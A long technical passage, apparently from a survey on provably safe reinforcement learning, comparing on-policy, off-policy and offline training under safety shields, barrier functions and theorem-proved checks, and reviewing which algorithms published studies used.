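The agent with the growing buffer learns off-policy, but it also learns online, because it acts in the environment throughout its training. The diagram could suggest otherwise, since it labels these arrangements "online", "off-policy" and "offline". Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022) redraw the diagram in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* and write "online or on-policy" as if the two terms meant the same thing.

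Whether an algorithm is off-policy is a separate question from whether it learns offline. Learning is online if the agent collects new data during training, and offline if it does not. Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy depends only on which policies' data it can learn from. PPO is on-policy and online, while SAC with a replay buffer is off-policy and online. Offline learning, which some papers call "fully off-policy" or "batch" reinforcement learning, has to be off-policy because the policy changes with every update while the data stays the same. Knowing only that a method is off-policy is therefore not enough to determine whether an untrained agent ever controlled the system.

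| | On-policy | Off-policy with a growing buffer | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the actions in the data | The current policy | The current policy and earlier ones; other controllers can contribute | An earlier controller, such as a human operator |
| New interaction during training | Usually the most, since each batch serves one round of updates | Often less, since old data stays in use | None |
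| What happens when the policy is bad | It acts, and the whole next batch comes from it | It acts, but its data joins a larger store | Nothing until the policy goes into use |
| Where a hard guarantee needs the safety function | Between policy and environment, from the first training step | Between policy and environment, from the first training step | Between policy and environment, from the first step in use |

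On-policy and off-policy agents both act before they have learned their task, so the safety function belongs in the same place for both. With off-policy learning, engineers can also have a cautious hand-written controller operate the system first and fill the replay buffer, so that the new policy can start learning before it takes over. PPO, which is on-policy, cannot learn from that controller's data without a correction.

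The risks of offline training also depend on how the data was collected. Levine and colleagues give the example of hospital records, which document treatments chosen by physicians and would exist even if no one trained on them. If a team instead collects data by having a robot try random actions, the robot runs the same risks as in online training, so the safety function has to be in place during collection, even though the learning happens later.

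### How often each algorithm uses a transition

In the settings that Krasowski and colleagues published for their simulated quadrotor, TD3 reuses data far more than PPO does. PPO collects 512 steps, passes over them 30 times in minibatches of 128, and then discards them. TD3 pauses after every 5 steps and draws 10 batches of 512 transitions from its buffer, which is 1,024 draws for each new transition.

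| Algorithm | New steps per round | Transitions used per round | Uses per new transition | Buffer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 512 | 15,360 | 30 | Current batch only |
| DQN | 2 | 256 | 128 | 1,000,000 |
| SAC | 32 | 16,384 | 512 | 500,000 |
| TD3 | 5 | 5,120 | 1,024 | 100,000 |

For the off-policy algorithms, these figures are averages. TD3 draws transitions at random, so how often one is drawn depends on how long it stays in the buffer and how full the buffer is. A transition that arrives when the buffer is full and stays for the next 100,000 steps is drawn about 1,024 times on average. One that arrives 1,000 steps before the end of training is drawn about ten times. The earliest transitions are drawn far more often because the buffer is nearly empty when they arrive.

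Krasowski and colleagues trained every algorithm on the quadrotor for 200,000 steps, so the TD3 agent spent as long in the environment as the PPO agent, even though TD3 reused more data. In that time, TD3 made about 400,000 updates to its critics and PPO made about 47,000 updates to its networks. Reusing data reduces the time an agent spends in the environment only if the agent reaches the required performance in fewer steps and the engineers then stop training.

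### Why less interaction is not a guarantee

Suppose an agent without a safety function breaks a safety limit once in 10,000 steps on average, independently at each step. Training for 200,000 steps then causes about 20 violations. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the data causes about 2, but the chance of at least one violation is still 86 per cent. Even with 2,000 steps, that chance is 18 per cent.

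Assuming a constant rate also overstates the efficient algorithm's advantage, because the agent has learned least at the beginning, when there is little data to reuse. Krasowski and colleagues set aside 10,000 of TD3's 60,000 steps for initial exploration in their pendulum task. Replay can shorten the training that follows but cannot make those first steps safer.

With a safety function, the agent commits no violations whether it trains for 2,000 steps or 200,000, as long as the assumptions behind the check are true. Shorter training can still be safer because those assumptions might be false. If the designers set the bound on wind speed too low, each additional hour of flight is another chance of a gust above it. Less interaction also reduces wear on the hardware and computing time for the check.

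### Offline learning moves the risk to deployment

Offline training itself harms nobody. Levine and colleagues suggest that it might be the only way to apply reinforcement learning to medical treatment, where a partly trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients. The difficulty arises when the trained policy is used, because training is only worthwhile if the new policy behaves differently from the old controller, and different behavior leads to different states. The resulting mismatch between the training data and the data the network receives in use is called distributional shift.

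Levine and colleagues illustrate how much damage it can do with two results that Ross and colleagues proved in 2011 for imitation learning. In this setting, the learner receives a set of states together with the best action in each, and trains a policy to reproduce those actions. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, and ε the policy's error rate on new states of the kind it trained on. The best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes per episode depends on where the states come from:

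- C + H² · ε, if the behaviour policy visited them.
- C + H · ε, if the learner ran its own policy and trained on the states it reached.

C is a constant. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the second term is 100 for the behaviour policy's states and 1 for the learner's own. An episode has only 100 steps, so the offline bound does not rule out a mistake at every step.

The extra factor of H arises because one mistake can lead to many more. Suppose a policy is right 99 per cent of the time on familiar states, but a single mistake takes the agent into states unlike any in the data, where every later action is wrong too. The chance that the agent has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to about 37 mistakes over a 100-step episode. A policy that has also trained on the states its own mistakes lead to can recover there, and makes one mistake per episode on average.

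Both bounds assume that someone can label every training state with the best action, including new states the learner reaches itself. Reinforcement learning normally has no such labels, so Levine and colleagues offer the comparison as a warning rather than a prediction. They also cite a later proof that quadratic growth with the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case for any offline reinforcement learning method. A mistake here means any action other than the best one, so 37 mistakes could include no collisions.

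The better bound carries a risk, because an imperfect policy has to act in the environment to discover the states in which it fails. Where a safety function is available, the argument for online training is strong, because the agent can visit the safe states that its own errors lead to and learn to recover from them without hurting anyone.

### Actions that nobody has tried

Distributional shift also disrupts training, because the algorithm has to estimate the value of actions missing from the data. Suppose a careful operator collected a dataset on the shelf from the first section and never went right in the third cell. Going right from the second cell earned good rewards, and the network generalises from this to estimate that, with one step left, going right in the third cell is worth 1.2. The true value is 0, and staying is worth 1.

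Q-learning uses the highest estimate in its target, so the target for going right from the second cell becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.08 instead of the correct 1.9. The error has now spread to an action that the data does contain. Further updates can spread it to earlier states, and the finished policy goes over the ledge. Actor-critic algorithms have the same problem.

An online agent without a safety function would soon correct the estimate by going right in the third cell, falling, receiving no reward, and lowering the value. An offline agent cannot try the action, so it never makes this correction. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which SAC trained on fixed data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy's return rose at first, then fell sharply. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the decline, so it differs from ordinary overfitting.

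One remedy is to keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, for example by limiting the KL divergence between them, but this can be too restrictive. If the behaviour policy chose evenly among three actions, the data covers all of them and the algorithm could safely pick the best. But a policy that always takes one action has a KL divergence of log 3, about 1.1, from an even choice, so any lower limit forces the new policy to sometimes take inferior actions. A constraint on the support avoids this because it excludes only actions that the behaviour policy hardly ever took and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest.

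Most of these methods must first estimate the behaviour policy from the data, and the estimate can be badly wrong. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a single-peaked model may put its peak in the middle, where the obstacle is. Small deviations can also add up over an episode. The known bound on how far the visited states can shift grows with 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. Levine and colleagues call this bound very loose in practice, however.

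Conservative Q-learning changes the critic's training objective instead of the policy. It adds a term that lowers the values of the actions the critic currently rates highest. In the shelf example, this term would push down the estimate of 1.2 for going right, while the recorded transitions would keep the estimate of about 1 for staying. With a suitable weight on the term, the estimates are provably no higher than the true values, but they tend to be much too low. A second version also raises the values of actions in the dataset. Its estimates are guaranteed to be no higher than the true values only when averaged over the policy's actions, but it performs better in practice. With a small dataset, this version can still undervalue good actions that rarely appear in the data.

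Other methods train several critics and treat an action's estimated value as unreliable when the critics disagree. In 2020, Levine and colleagues judged that these methods performed worse than policy constraints and conservative critics, because neural networks rarely give reliable estimates of their own uncertainty.

All of these conservative methods keep the policy near the data or its value estimates low, but none of them checks whether an action is safe. A policy that stays close to a reckless driver's data will drive recklessly. Engineers who have a safety function can add it when they deploy the offline policy, and the hard guarantee then holds from the first step. The function can also help during offline training, since evaluating it requires only a state, an action and the verified model. In the shelf example, φ rejects going right in the third cell, so an algorithm that leaves rejected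 actions out of its targets would compute 1.9. It could still overvalue actions that are safe but absent from the data.

### Guarantees from a dataset alone

Without a verified model, a dataset can still support a weaker kind of guarantee. In safe policy improvement, the algorithm starts from a baseline policy and looks for a new policy that is, with high probability, at least about as good. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition as

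P(J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

where J is the expected return in the real environment, ζ is a tolerance and δ is the accepted chance of failure. "Safe" refers here to the return. The new policy may even be slightly worse than the baseline, by up to ζ.

A tight guarantee of this kind requires a lot of data for every state and action. The SPIBB algorithm therefore improves the policy only where it has enough examples. If an action occurs no more than a set number of times in a state, SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions with enough examples.

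Suppose the baseline policy in the third cell of the shelf goes left with probability 0.2, stays with 0.7 and goes right with 0.1. The dataset contains 10, 35 and 5 examples of these actions, and the threshold is 8. SPIBB moves the 0.2 probability of going left to staying, which rises to 0.9. It leaves the probability of going right unchanged because 5 examples are below the threshold. The new policy has a higher return, but in this cell it still steps over the ledge one time in ten. Galesloot and colleagues point out that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and gives no guarantee about safety itself.

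Their remedy is a probabilistic shield that they compute from the same dataset:

1. Estimate the probability of each transition from the data, and put an interval around the estimate. The interval extends by η = √(ln(2/δ′) / 2N) on either side, where N is the number of times the action occurs in that state and δ′ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong.
2. Specify which states are unsafe and which are targets. The agent should reach a target without entering an unsafe state first.
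3. For each action, compute the probability of success under the least favourable model that fits the intervals, assuming that the agent chooses the best actions afterwards. Remove the action if this probability is too low.

Policy improvement then runs as usual with the remaining actions. No agent has to act in the environment, because the shield restricts this calculation directly.

The intervals make the shield stricter when data is scarce. Suppose an action either reaches the target or ends in an unsafe state, and 5 out of 100 recorded attempts ended in an unsafe state. If the model has 100 transitions and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance that any interval is wrong, δ′ is 0.0005 and η is 0.20. The worst-case probability of an unsafe outcome is 0.25. With 500 unsafe outcomes in 10,000 attempts, η falls to 0.02 and the worst-case probability to 0.07. A shield that requires a 90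 per cent chance of success rejects the action on the smaller dataset and allows it on the larger one.

The resulting guarantee allows for failure in two ways. With probability up to δ, the dataset is misleading enough that the real environment lies outside the intervals and the calculation no longer applies. Even if the intervals are right, the shield permits some risk by design. Like the drone shield in the first section, it also ignores risks the agent has already taken. The method requires prior knowledge of which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not of how likely those transitions are.

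Galesloot and colleagues tested shielded policy improvement on four benchmarks. It had better average and worst-case performance than the unshielded version, particularly with little data. It also prevented unsafe policies in most cases, which is well short of a hard guarantee.

### Data gathered under a safety function

A safety function also affects the data that the agent learns from. If the log records executed actions, it contains no action that φ rejected and, by the induction proof, no unsafe state. The learning algorithm therefore never sees the results of rejected actions, even if the agent trains online for years. A critic that overvalues going right in the third cell never receives the transition that would correct it. While φ is in place, this error only causes needless interventions when the policy keeps proposing the action. If the engineers remove φ after training, the agent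 may go over the ledge, so a long record without violations is not a reason to remove φ.

The data can be uneven even among safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues note that projecting unsafe actions to the nearest safe one makes the agent try actions at the edge of the safe set disproportionately often. Replacing every unsafe proposal with a fixed failsafe action similarly over-represents that action. Random replacement spreads the extra attempts evenly over the safe set. These gaps and concentrations carry over when the log is reused for offline learning.

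Gaps in offline data matter most when engineers improve the verified model and φ begins to accept actions it used to reject. An online agent can try these actions, since they are now provably safe, but an offline learner has no data on them and must guess or exclude them. A shield like that of Galesloot and colleagues would exclude many of them, because an untried action gets the widest possible interval and fails the worst-case test if any of its outcomes is dangerous enough.

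Engineers also cannot tell from the log how cautious φ is. The log can be free of violations whether φ rejects only unsafe actions or also rejects half of the safe ones. To find out which, they have to check the rejected actions with a more precise model or in a simulator.

Logged data is still a good starting point. Prudencio and colleagues note that a policy trained offline is probably safer and cheaper to tune online than a random one. Levine and colleagues describe QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts and still improved considerably with online training afterwards. An off-policy algorithm suits this sequence because the logged data can go straight into its replay buffer. But "probably safer" describes the average policy, not every policy, so the safety function has to be active from the first online step.

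## Which algorithms provably safe studies have used

Researchers have trained both on-policy and off-policy algorithms under verified safety checks, and two early studies tried one of each under the same check. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues is the broadest list of this work, but it does not show which algorithms the studies used, so that information has to come from the individual papers.

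### The 47 studies in the survey

The survey began with a search of Scopus and IEEE Xplore, two databases of scientific papers, for English-language work on reinforcement learning. The title had to contain "learning" and a word beginning with "safe", "verif", "formal" or "shield". The search found 620 papers. Screening titles and abstracts reduced these to 160, and close reading left 47 that met the definition of provably safe. The survey excludes algorithms that use a model of the system to optimise the policy, though the safety function always needs such a model.

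Krasowski and colleagues sort the 47 studies by how they handle unsafe actions. Action replacement, used in 21 studies, swaps an unsafe action for a safe one. Action projection, used in 16, moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Action masking, used in the other 10, lets the agent choose only among safe actions. Driving is the most common application, with 18 studies, followed by aerial vehicles with 11. A few studies cover both.

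Of the twenty studies that present a method not tied to one application, fourteen use continuous actions and six use discrete ones. The type of action is closely related to the safety mechanism. All eight projection methods use continuous actions, because projection picks the nearest safe action, which requires a distance between actions that a list of discrete options may not have. All three masking methods use discrete actions, and the survey reports no earlier masking method for continuous ones. Choosing one of these mechanisms therefore often rules out some algorithms, since DQN cannot handle continuous actions, and DDPG and TD3 cannot handle discrete ones.

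The survey lists the verification technique, action space, training data format and test tasks for each of the twenty methods, but it has no column for the learning algorithm.

Some of the listed methods also lack a hard guarantee as published, because the survey includes methods that allow unbounded disturbances if they would be provably safe with bounded ones. For example, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) used a check based on predictive control but estimated the system's dynamics with a statistical model that cannot exclude large errors.

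### Discrete shields with Q-learning, SARSA and DQN

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), one of the earliest studies in the survey, treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent's side chooses the actions, and the environment chooses what happens next within the limits of a simplified model. The agent's side wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. Model checking, described in the first section, finds the states from which the agent's side can always win, and the shield keeps the system in those states. The safety rules can also cover sequences of events, such as how long a valve must stay open.

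Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at the highest rate, with no outflow, add 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 94 litres to the forbidden level of 100. The complete game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

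The authors trained Q-learning, which is off-policy, and SARSA, which is on-policy, on this task, each with and without the same shield. All four versions found an optimal policy, and the two shielded versions found it much sooner. The authors used the experiment to study the shield and drew no conclusion about the algorithms. A task with two actions is also too simple to reveal much about how neural networks would behave.

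The other experiments used only off-policy algorithms. In two grid worlds, a robot with tabular Q-learning had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. In the larger grid, it also had to avoid a moving opponent. The agent could give the shield a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. The agent also updated its values for the rejected actions, so it could make up to four updates per step. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the shortest route. These extra updates suit a table of action values because each entry is separate. A policy gradient method would wrongly treat them as additional samples of the policy's choices.

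A DQN agent learned to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block by choosing one of eight headings. The shield's only input was which side had a wall less than 60 pixels away, in a world 480 pixels wide. This was enough to prevent every crash, whereas the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agent also learned faster.

In the Atari game Seaquest, another DQN agent steered a submarine using only the screen images. The shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. It enforced two rules about when to surface, and the agent's score was about the same with and without the shield.

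Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain why they chose these algorithms, but they argue that the shield does not depend on the choice. The shield and the environment together form a new Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges under the shield. This requires the shield to choose replacement actions by a fixed rule throughout training. In general, the agent must also observe the shield's internal state, such as how long the valve has been open. The argument does not cover learning speed, and it adds little for DQN, which has no general convergence guarantee even without a shield.

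### Barrier functions with TRPO and DDPG

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, tested an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm on continuous actions. They describe the system by

s′ = f(s) + g(s) · a + d(s)

where f and g form a known model, possibly a crude one, and d is whatever the model leaves out. During training, a Gaussian process estimates d from the recorded transitions. This is a statistical method that gives both an estimate and a standard deviation for each state.

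Before each step, a filter looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that stops the barrier function h, which is zero at the edge of the safe region, from falling too fast. The condition is

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) · h(s)

for every value of d within k standard deviations of the estimate. The constant η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 0.2, a system at h = 1 may drop to 0.8 in one step and to 0.64 in the next, but it can never cross zero. If the motors are too weak to meet the condition, the filter comes as close as it can. The guarantee then covers a larger region than the designer intended.

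Even when the filter always succeeds, the guarantee is only probabilistic unless the model is complete. The paper proves that the system stays in the safe region with probability 1 − δ, where δ depends on k, the number of standard deviations allowed for error, and it gives k = 2 as the setting for 95 per cent confidence. But that confidence applies to a single state, and the guarantee for a whole run requires the error to stay within the range in every state the system visits. If the errors were independent, the chance of this over a 100-step episode would be 0.6 per cent. An error outside the range does not necessarily cause a violation, since the system may be far from the edge of the safe region.

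A filter alone would keep the system safe, but the policy would keep proposing the same unsafe actions. Cheng and colleagues therefore add all the filter's earlier corrections to the policy's output, so each update starts from the behaviour the system executed. Computing these corrections exactly would require storing every earlier policy, so they train a second neural network to predict the sum of the corrections. Because the filter checks the combined action, errors in the second network cannot weaken the safety guarantee.

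The authors point out that their framework accepts any model-free algorithm. They chose policy gradient methods because these perform well on continuous control, with TRPO as the on-policy example and DDPG as the off-policy one. They could also prove slightly more about TRPO, namely that an update cannot reduce the expected return by more than

2γλD / (1 − γ)²

where D is the limit on the size of the update and λ is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute size. This is a weak reason to prefer TRPO. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of λD is 19,800. The bound also applies to the controller before the filter's latest correction, and the authors note that it may no longer hold once the second network replaces the exact corrections.

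The first task was to balance a simulated pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The known model overstated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40 per cent. In the second task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and tried to save fuel. The filter enforced a distance of 2 metres between cars, and the reward encouraged 3 metres.

| Algorithm | Pendulum | Car following |
|---|---|---|
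| TRPO alone | Left the safe region; sometimes learned a good policy | Collisions in almost all trials; sometimes learned a good policy |
| TRPO with filter | Stayed safe; quickly came close to the optimum | No violations; learned faster and better than TRPO alone |
| DDPG alone | Left the safe region; sometimes learned a good policy | Collisions in almost all trials; very poor performance |
| DDPG with filter | Stayed safe; quickly came close to the optimum | No violations; better than DDPG alone, but no good policy |

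By the end of training on the pendulum, the filter had stopped intervening for both algorithms, because their combined actions were already safe. In the car task, the filter prevented every violation even though DDPG never learned to drive well.

These results don't show that on-policy algorithms work better under a filter. DDPG also failed the car task without a filter, so its well-known sensitivity to settings may be the cause. The comparison did not include TD3 or SAC, which address some of DDPG's weaknesses.

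### Theorem proving with PPO

In most of this work, the safety function receives exact positions from a simulator. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, gave it camera images instead. An object detector first estimates where the safety-relevant objects are. The authors trained the detector before reinforcement learning began, using one picture of each object pasted onto a background in many positions and rotations. The check then decides whether the proposed action is safe given these positions. If it is not, the system executes a random safe action. (The survey describes a fixed failsafe action here, but the authors' published algorithm draws one at random.)

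The check comes from a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. An engineer writes down the physics, the starting conditions and a rule for the controller, and the prover verifies that a controller which obeys the rule can never reach an unsafe state. In the authors' simplest example, a vehicle moves in a straight line towards a fixed obstacle. Let v be its speed, B its strongest braking, T the time until the next decision, and D the distance to the obstacle minus a margin for perception errors. The rule accepts an acceleration a if

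2BD > v² + (a + B) · (aT² + 2Tv)

If we divide both sides by 2B, the right-hand side becomes the distance the vehicle covers before its next decision plus the distance it then needs to stop. Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and decides every half second. Accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 17.35 metres, holding the speed requires 15, and full braking requires 10. If D is 16 metres, the vehicle may hold its speed or brake, but not accelerate. If a less accurate detector requires another 1.5 metres of margin, D falls to 14.5 metres and the vehicle may no longer hold its speed either.

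The guarantee is hard as long as the detector's error stays within the assumed bound and the model of the physics is correct. The authors trained PPO with and without the check on four tasks:

- In the XO task, the agent collects crosses and avoids circles.
- In cruise control, it follows another vehicle at a fixed distance.
- In goal finding, it reaches a target among obstacles, and hitting one ends the episode.
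- In the clean-up task, it collects pieces of litter for reward and then goes to a target. Hitting an obstacle is unsafe but creates more litter to collect, so the reward encourages unsafe behaviour.

| Task | Reward, PPO alone | Reward, PPO with check | Unsafe actions, PPO alone | Unsafe actions, PPO with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
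| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean-up | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

These are medians over at least four training runs. The check nearly doubled the reward in cruise control and made no difference in the XO task. Neither version learned the other two tasks well, so the small differences there mean little.

Hunt and colleagues used PPO because it collects data in batches and prevents overly large updates, which they credit with better stability and sample efficiency. They are presumably comparing it with simpler policy gradient methods, since off-policy algorithms usually need less data. They also prove that any algorithm that finds the best policy in the original environment will find the best safe policy under their check. They tested only PPO, so their results do not show whether an off-policy algorithm would have earned more reward in the tasks that PPO failed to learn.

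### Reachability analysis and a reused agent

A quadrotor has too many state variables for some of the methods in the first section. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2020) simplify the problem by verifying short planned trajectories. A low-level controller then follows the chosen trajectory using the full dynamics.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022), by Kochdumper and colleagues, gives the equations for the quadrotor version. In each of the three spatial directions, the agent chooses a target speed u. If the quadrotor starts with speed v and acceleration a, its planned speed at time t is

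v + at − (2a + 3(v − u))t² + (a + 2(v − u))t³

At t = 1, this expression equals u and the acceleration is zero. For example, a quadrotor that starts from rest and aims for 2 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second halfway through, and has covered 1 metre by the time it reaches its target speed. A similar curve then brings it back to a standstill, and the whole plan lasts 3 seconds. Because a quadrotor can hover safely among fixed obstacles, it can stay safe once the plan has brought it to a stop. The check must also allow for the difference between the planned path and the path flown.

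If the agent proposes an unsafe plan, the safeguard samples several alternatives near it and executes the closest safe one. If none is safe, it executes a failsafe action. This resembles projection but does not require solving an optimisation problem. Each decision covers a stretch of flight rather than a single motor command, so the agent collects fewer transitions per minute. An off-policy algorithm is attractive here because it can reuse transitions.

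Kochdumper and colleagues replaced the sampling with projection, an exact search for the nearest safe action. To compare the two safeguards, they ran the agent that Shao and colleagues had trained through 100 tunnels with different obstacles and measured how much each safeguard changed its actions. Engineers can therefore replace the safety check after training, whichever algorithm produced the policy. However, this agent had learned under the original safeguard. An agent trained with projection from the start would have received different data and might have learned a different policy.

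The survey describes several other systems by their safety check without naming the learning algorithm:

- Fulton and Platzer (2018) used theorem proving for adaptive cruise control and masked the unsafe actions. Each action, such as accelerating or braking, has its own formula that determines when it is available.
- Anderson and colleagues (2020) used a linear model with worst-case errors to compute a region that the system never has to leave. They replaced unsafe actions on a pendulum and several other tasks with continuous actions.
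- Selim and colleagues published two methods in 2022, both of which use reachability analysis for continuous actions and were tested on a quadrotor and a mobile robot. One replaces an unsafe action with an action that steers the system away from the unsafe region, and can also handle unknown dynamics. The other looks for the nearest safe action.
- Thumm and Althoff (2022) replaced unsafe actions of a robot arm in a detailed simulation.

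We can't tell from these descriptions whether the systems are on-policy or off-policy. Their continuous actions rule out DQN, but they could have been trained with PPO or TRPO, which are on-policy, or with DDPG, TD3 or SAC, which are off-policy.

### Hidden states and ready-made shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes shields for agents that can't observe everything that matters for safety. The main experiments use REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, which is close to the basic on-policy loop described earlier. Unlike the unshielded agents, the shielded agents never violated the safety specification. They also learned faster, and adding an estimate of the hidden state helped further. REINFORCE still failed to converge in some tasks, which offered little reward to learn from. The main observations generally held in repeat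 experiments with other algorithms.

The study also tests removing the shield after the agent has started learning, either all at once after 1,000 episodes or gradually, by lowering the probability that it acts from 1 to 0. With gradual removal, the agent performed about as well as one that kept its shield. This result concerns only performance, because the formal guarantee ends as soon as the shield can fail to act.

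By 2026, researchers could set up such experiments with little code. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a workflow that fits into an ordinary Python training script. One function call translates a grid world into a model for PRISM, a program for probabilistic model checking. The user does not have to write or inspect this model and needs to compute the shield only once, before training. The study trains its agents with PPO and MaskablePPO, a version of PPO that gives forbidden actions a probability of zero. Both come from the widely used Stable-Baselines library.

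The study demonstrates the workflow on two tasks, averaging results over five training runs for each setting. In the first task, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. The model checker computes the agent's lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and the shield uses a threshold to decide which actions to allow. In the second, an opponent tries to catch the agent, and the shield assumes that the opponent plays optimally. The agent can then concentrate on its task because it does not have to get caught to learn how to escape.

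If the threshold permits some risk, the guarantee is only probabilistic. ProSh, the 2025 method mentioned in the first section, also does not provide a hard guarantee.

### What decided the choice of algorithm

The table lists the studies whose algorithms are known. A dash means that no reason is known.

| Study | Algorithm | Kind | Action space | Safety method | Guarantee | Reason for the algorithm |
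|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Q-learning, DQN | Off-policy | Discrete | Shield from a safety game | Hard | None given |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, water tank | SARSA | On-policy | Discrete | Shield from a safety game | Hard | None given |
| Cheng and colleagues | TRPO | On-policy | Continuous | Barrier function, projection | Probabilistic | Policy gradients do well on continuous control |
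| Cheng and colleagues | DDPG | Off-policy | Continuous | Barrier function, projection | Probabilistic | Policy gradients do well on continuous control |
| Hunt and colleagues | PPO | On-policy | Discrete | Theorem proving, replacement | Hard, if the detector's error stays within its bound | Stability and sample efficiency |
| Krasowski and colleagues | PPO | On-policy | Both | Replacement, projection and masking | Hard | Common algorithm, chosen for comparison |
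| Krasowski and colleagues | DQN, TD3, SAC | Off-policy | Discrete for DQN, continuous for the others | Replacement, projection and masking | Hard | Common algorithms, chosen for comparison |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* | REINFORCE in the main results | On-policy | Discrete | Shield | Hard, for the model | — |
| *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* | MaskablePPO | On-policy | Discrete | Masking by model checking | Probabilistic if the threshold permits risk | — |

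The action space explains these choices of algorithm better than the safety guarantee does. Q-learning, SARSA and DQN appear only with discrete actions, and TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC only with continuous ones. PPO appears with both. Studies with hard guarantees use both on-policy and off-policy algorithms, and so do studies with probabilistic guarantees, as the proofs would suggest. The table covers too few studies to estimate how common each algorithm is in the field.

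Available software probably also influences the choice of algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues used an existing implementation of DQN for Seaquest, and both Krasowski and colleagues and the 2026 shielding study relied on Stable-Baselines. A researcher whose contribution is a new safety check has good reason to combine it with a standard algorithm that other people can run. Fashion may also play a part, since DQN became well known before PPO existed. The chosen algorithm was therefore not necessarily the best one for learning under the check.

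Few studies tested their choice of algorithm. The water tank task was too easy to show a difference between Q-learning and SARSA, and the car-following comparison used an off-policy algorithm that also failed without the filter. Some application studies in the survey compared ways of correcting actions instead. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021), for example, found that masking converged slightly faster than projection in driving. Wang (2022) found that an agent with masking reached its goal less often than one with projection, but the masked agent's coarser action space, with only three actions, could explain the difference.

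In the survey's own experiment, Krasowski and colleagues ran on-policy and off-policy algorithms under the same safety functions, with ten random seeds for each configuration. The published results of most other studies show that an algorithm worked in a particular set-up, but not that the researchers tried the alternatives and found them worse.

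## Putting the safety check into the training loop

The safety function φ accepts or rejects actions, but the system must act at every step, so it also needs a way to obtain an action that φ accepts. With replacement and projection, the policy can propose any action, and a later component corrects the unsafe ones. With masking, the policy can choose only among actions that φ accepts. The methods differ in what they require of the learning algorithm and in which actions they send to the environment.

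### Replacement

Replacement executes the proposed action a if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes another one:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

The replacement function ψ always returns an action from the provably safe action set Aφ(s). Krasowski and colleagues describe two common versions. Random replacement chooses among the safe actions with equal probability, so it needs the whole safe set or a way to sample from it. Failsafe replacement calls a fixed controller, such as one that brakes. Only the failsafe version is feasible when the safe set takes too long to compute at every step.

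*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests two other choices, the action with the lowest risk or the safe action with the highest learned value. Fisac and colleagues (2019), cited in the survey, chose the action that takes the system furthest from the unsafe region, and argued that this works better than projection on real systems with uncertain dynamics. The survey also cites Ceusters and colleagues (2023), who compared the two common versions in energy management and got better results with a failsafe controller. The best choice probably depends on how good the failsafe action is for the task.

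Replacement does not require a particular learning algorithm. Engineers can implement it in a wrapper around the environment without changing the training code, for both discrete and continuous actions.

### Projection

Projection looks for the safe action â that is closest to the proposed one:

minimise dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1

If the proposed action is safe, it stays unchanged. Otherwise, the difficulty of finding the nearest safe action depends on the form of the safety condition.

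A control barrier function h, which is zero at the edge of the safe region, gives a convenient form if the action enters the dynamics linearly, as in ds/dt = m(s) + b(s) · a. The condition is then

∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s) · â) ≥ −α(h(s))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. (The survey prints this condition without the minus sign, which would force h to grow throughout the safe region.) In any given state, only â is unknown, so the condition is a linear inequality. With squared Euclidean distance, the search becomes a quadratic program, a standard problem that solvers handle quickly.

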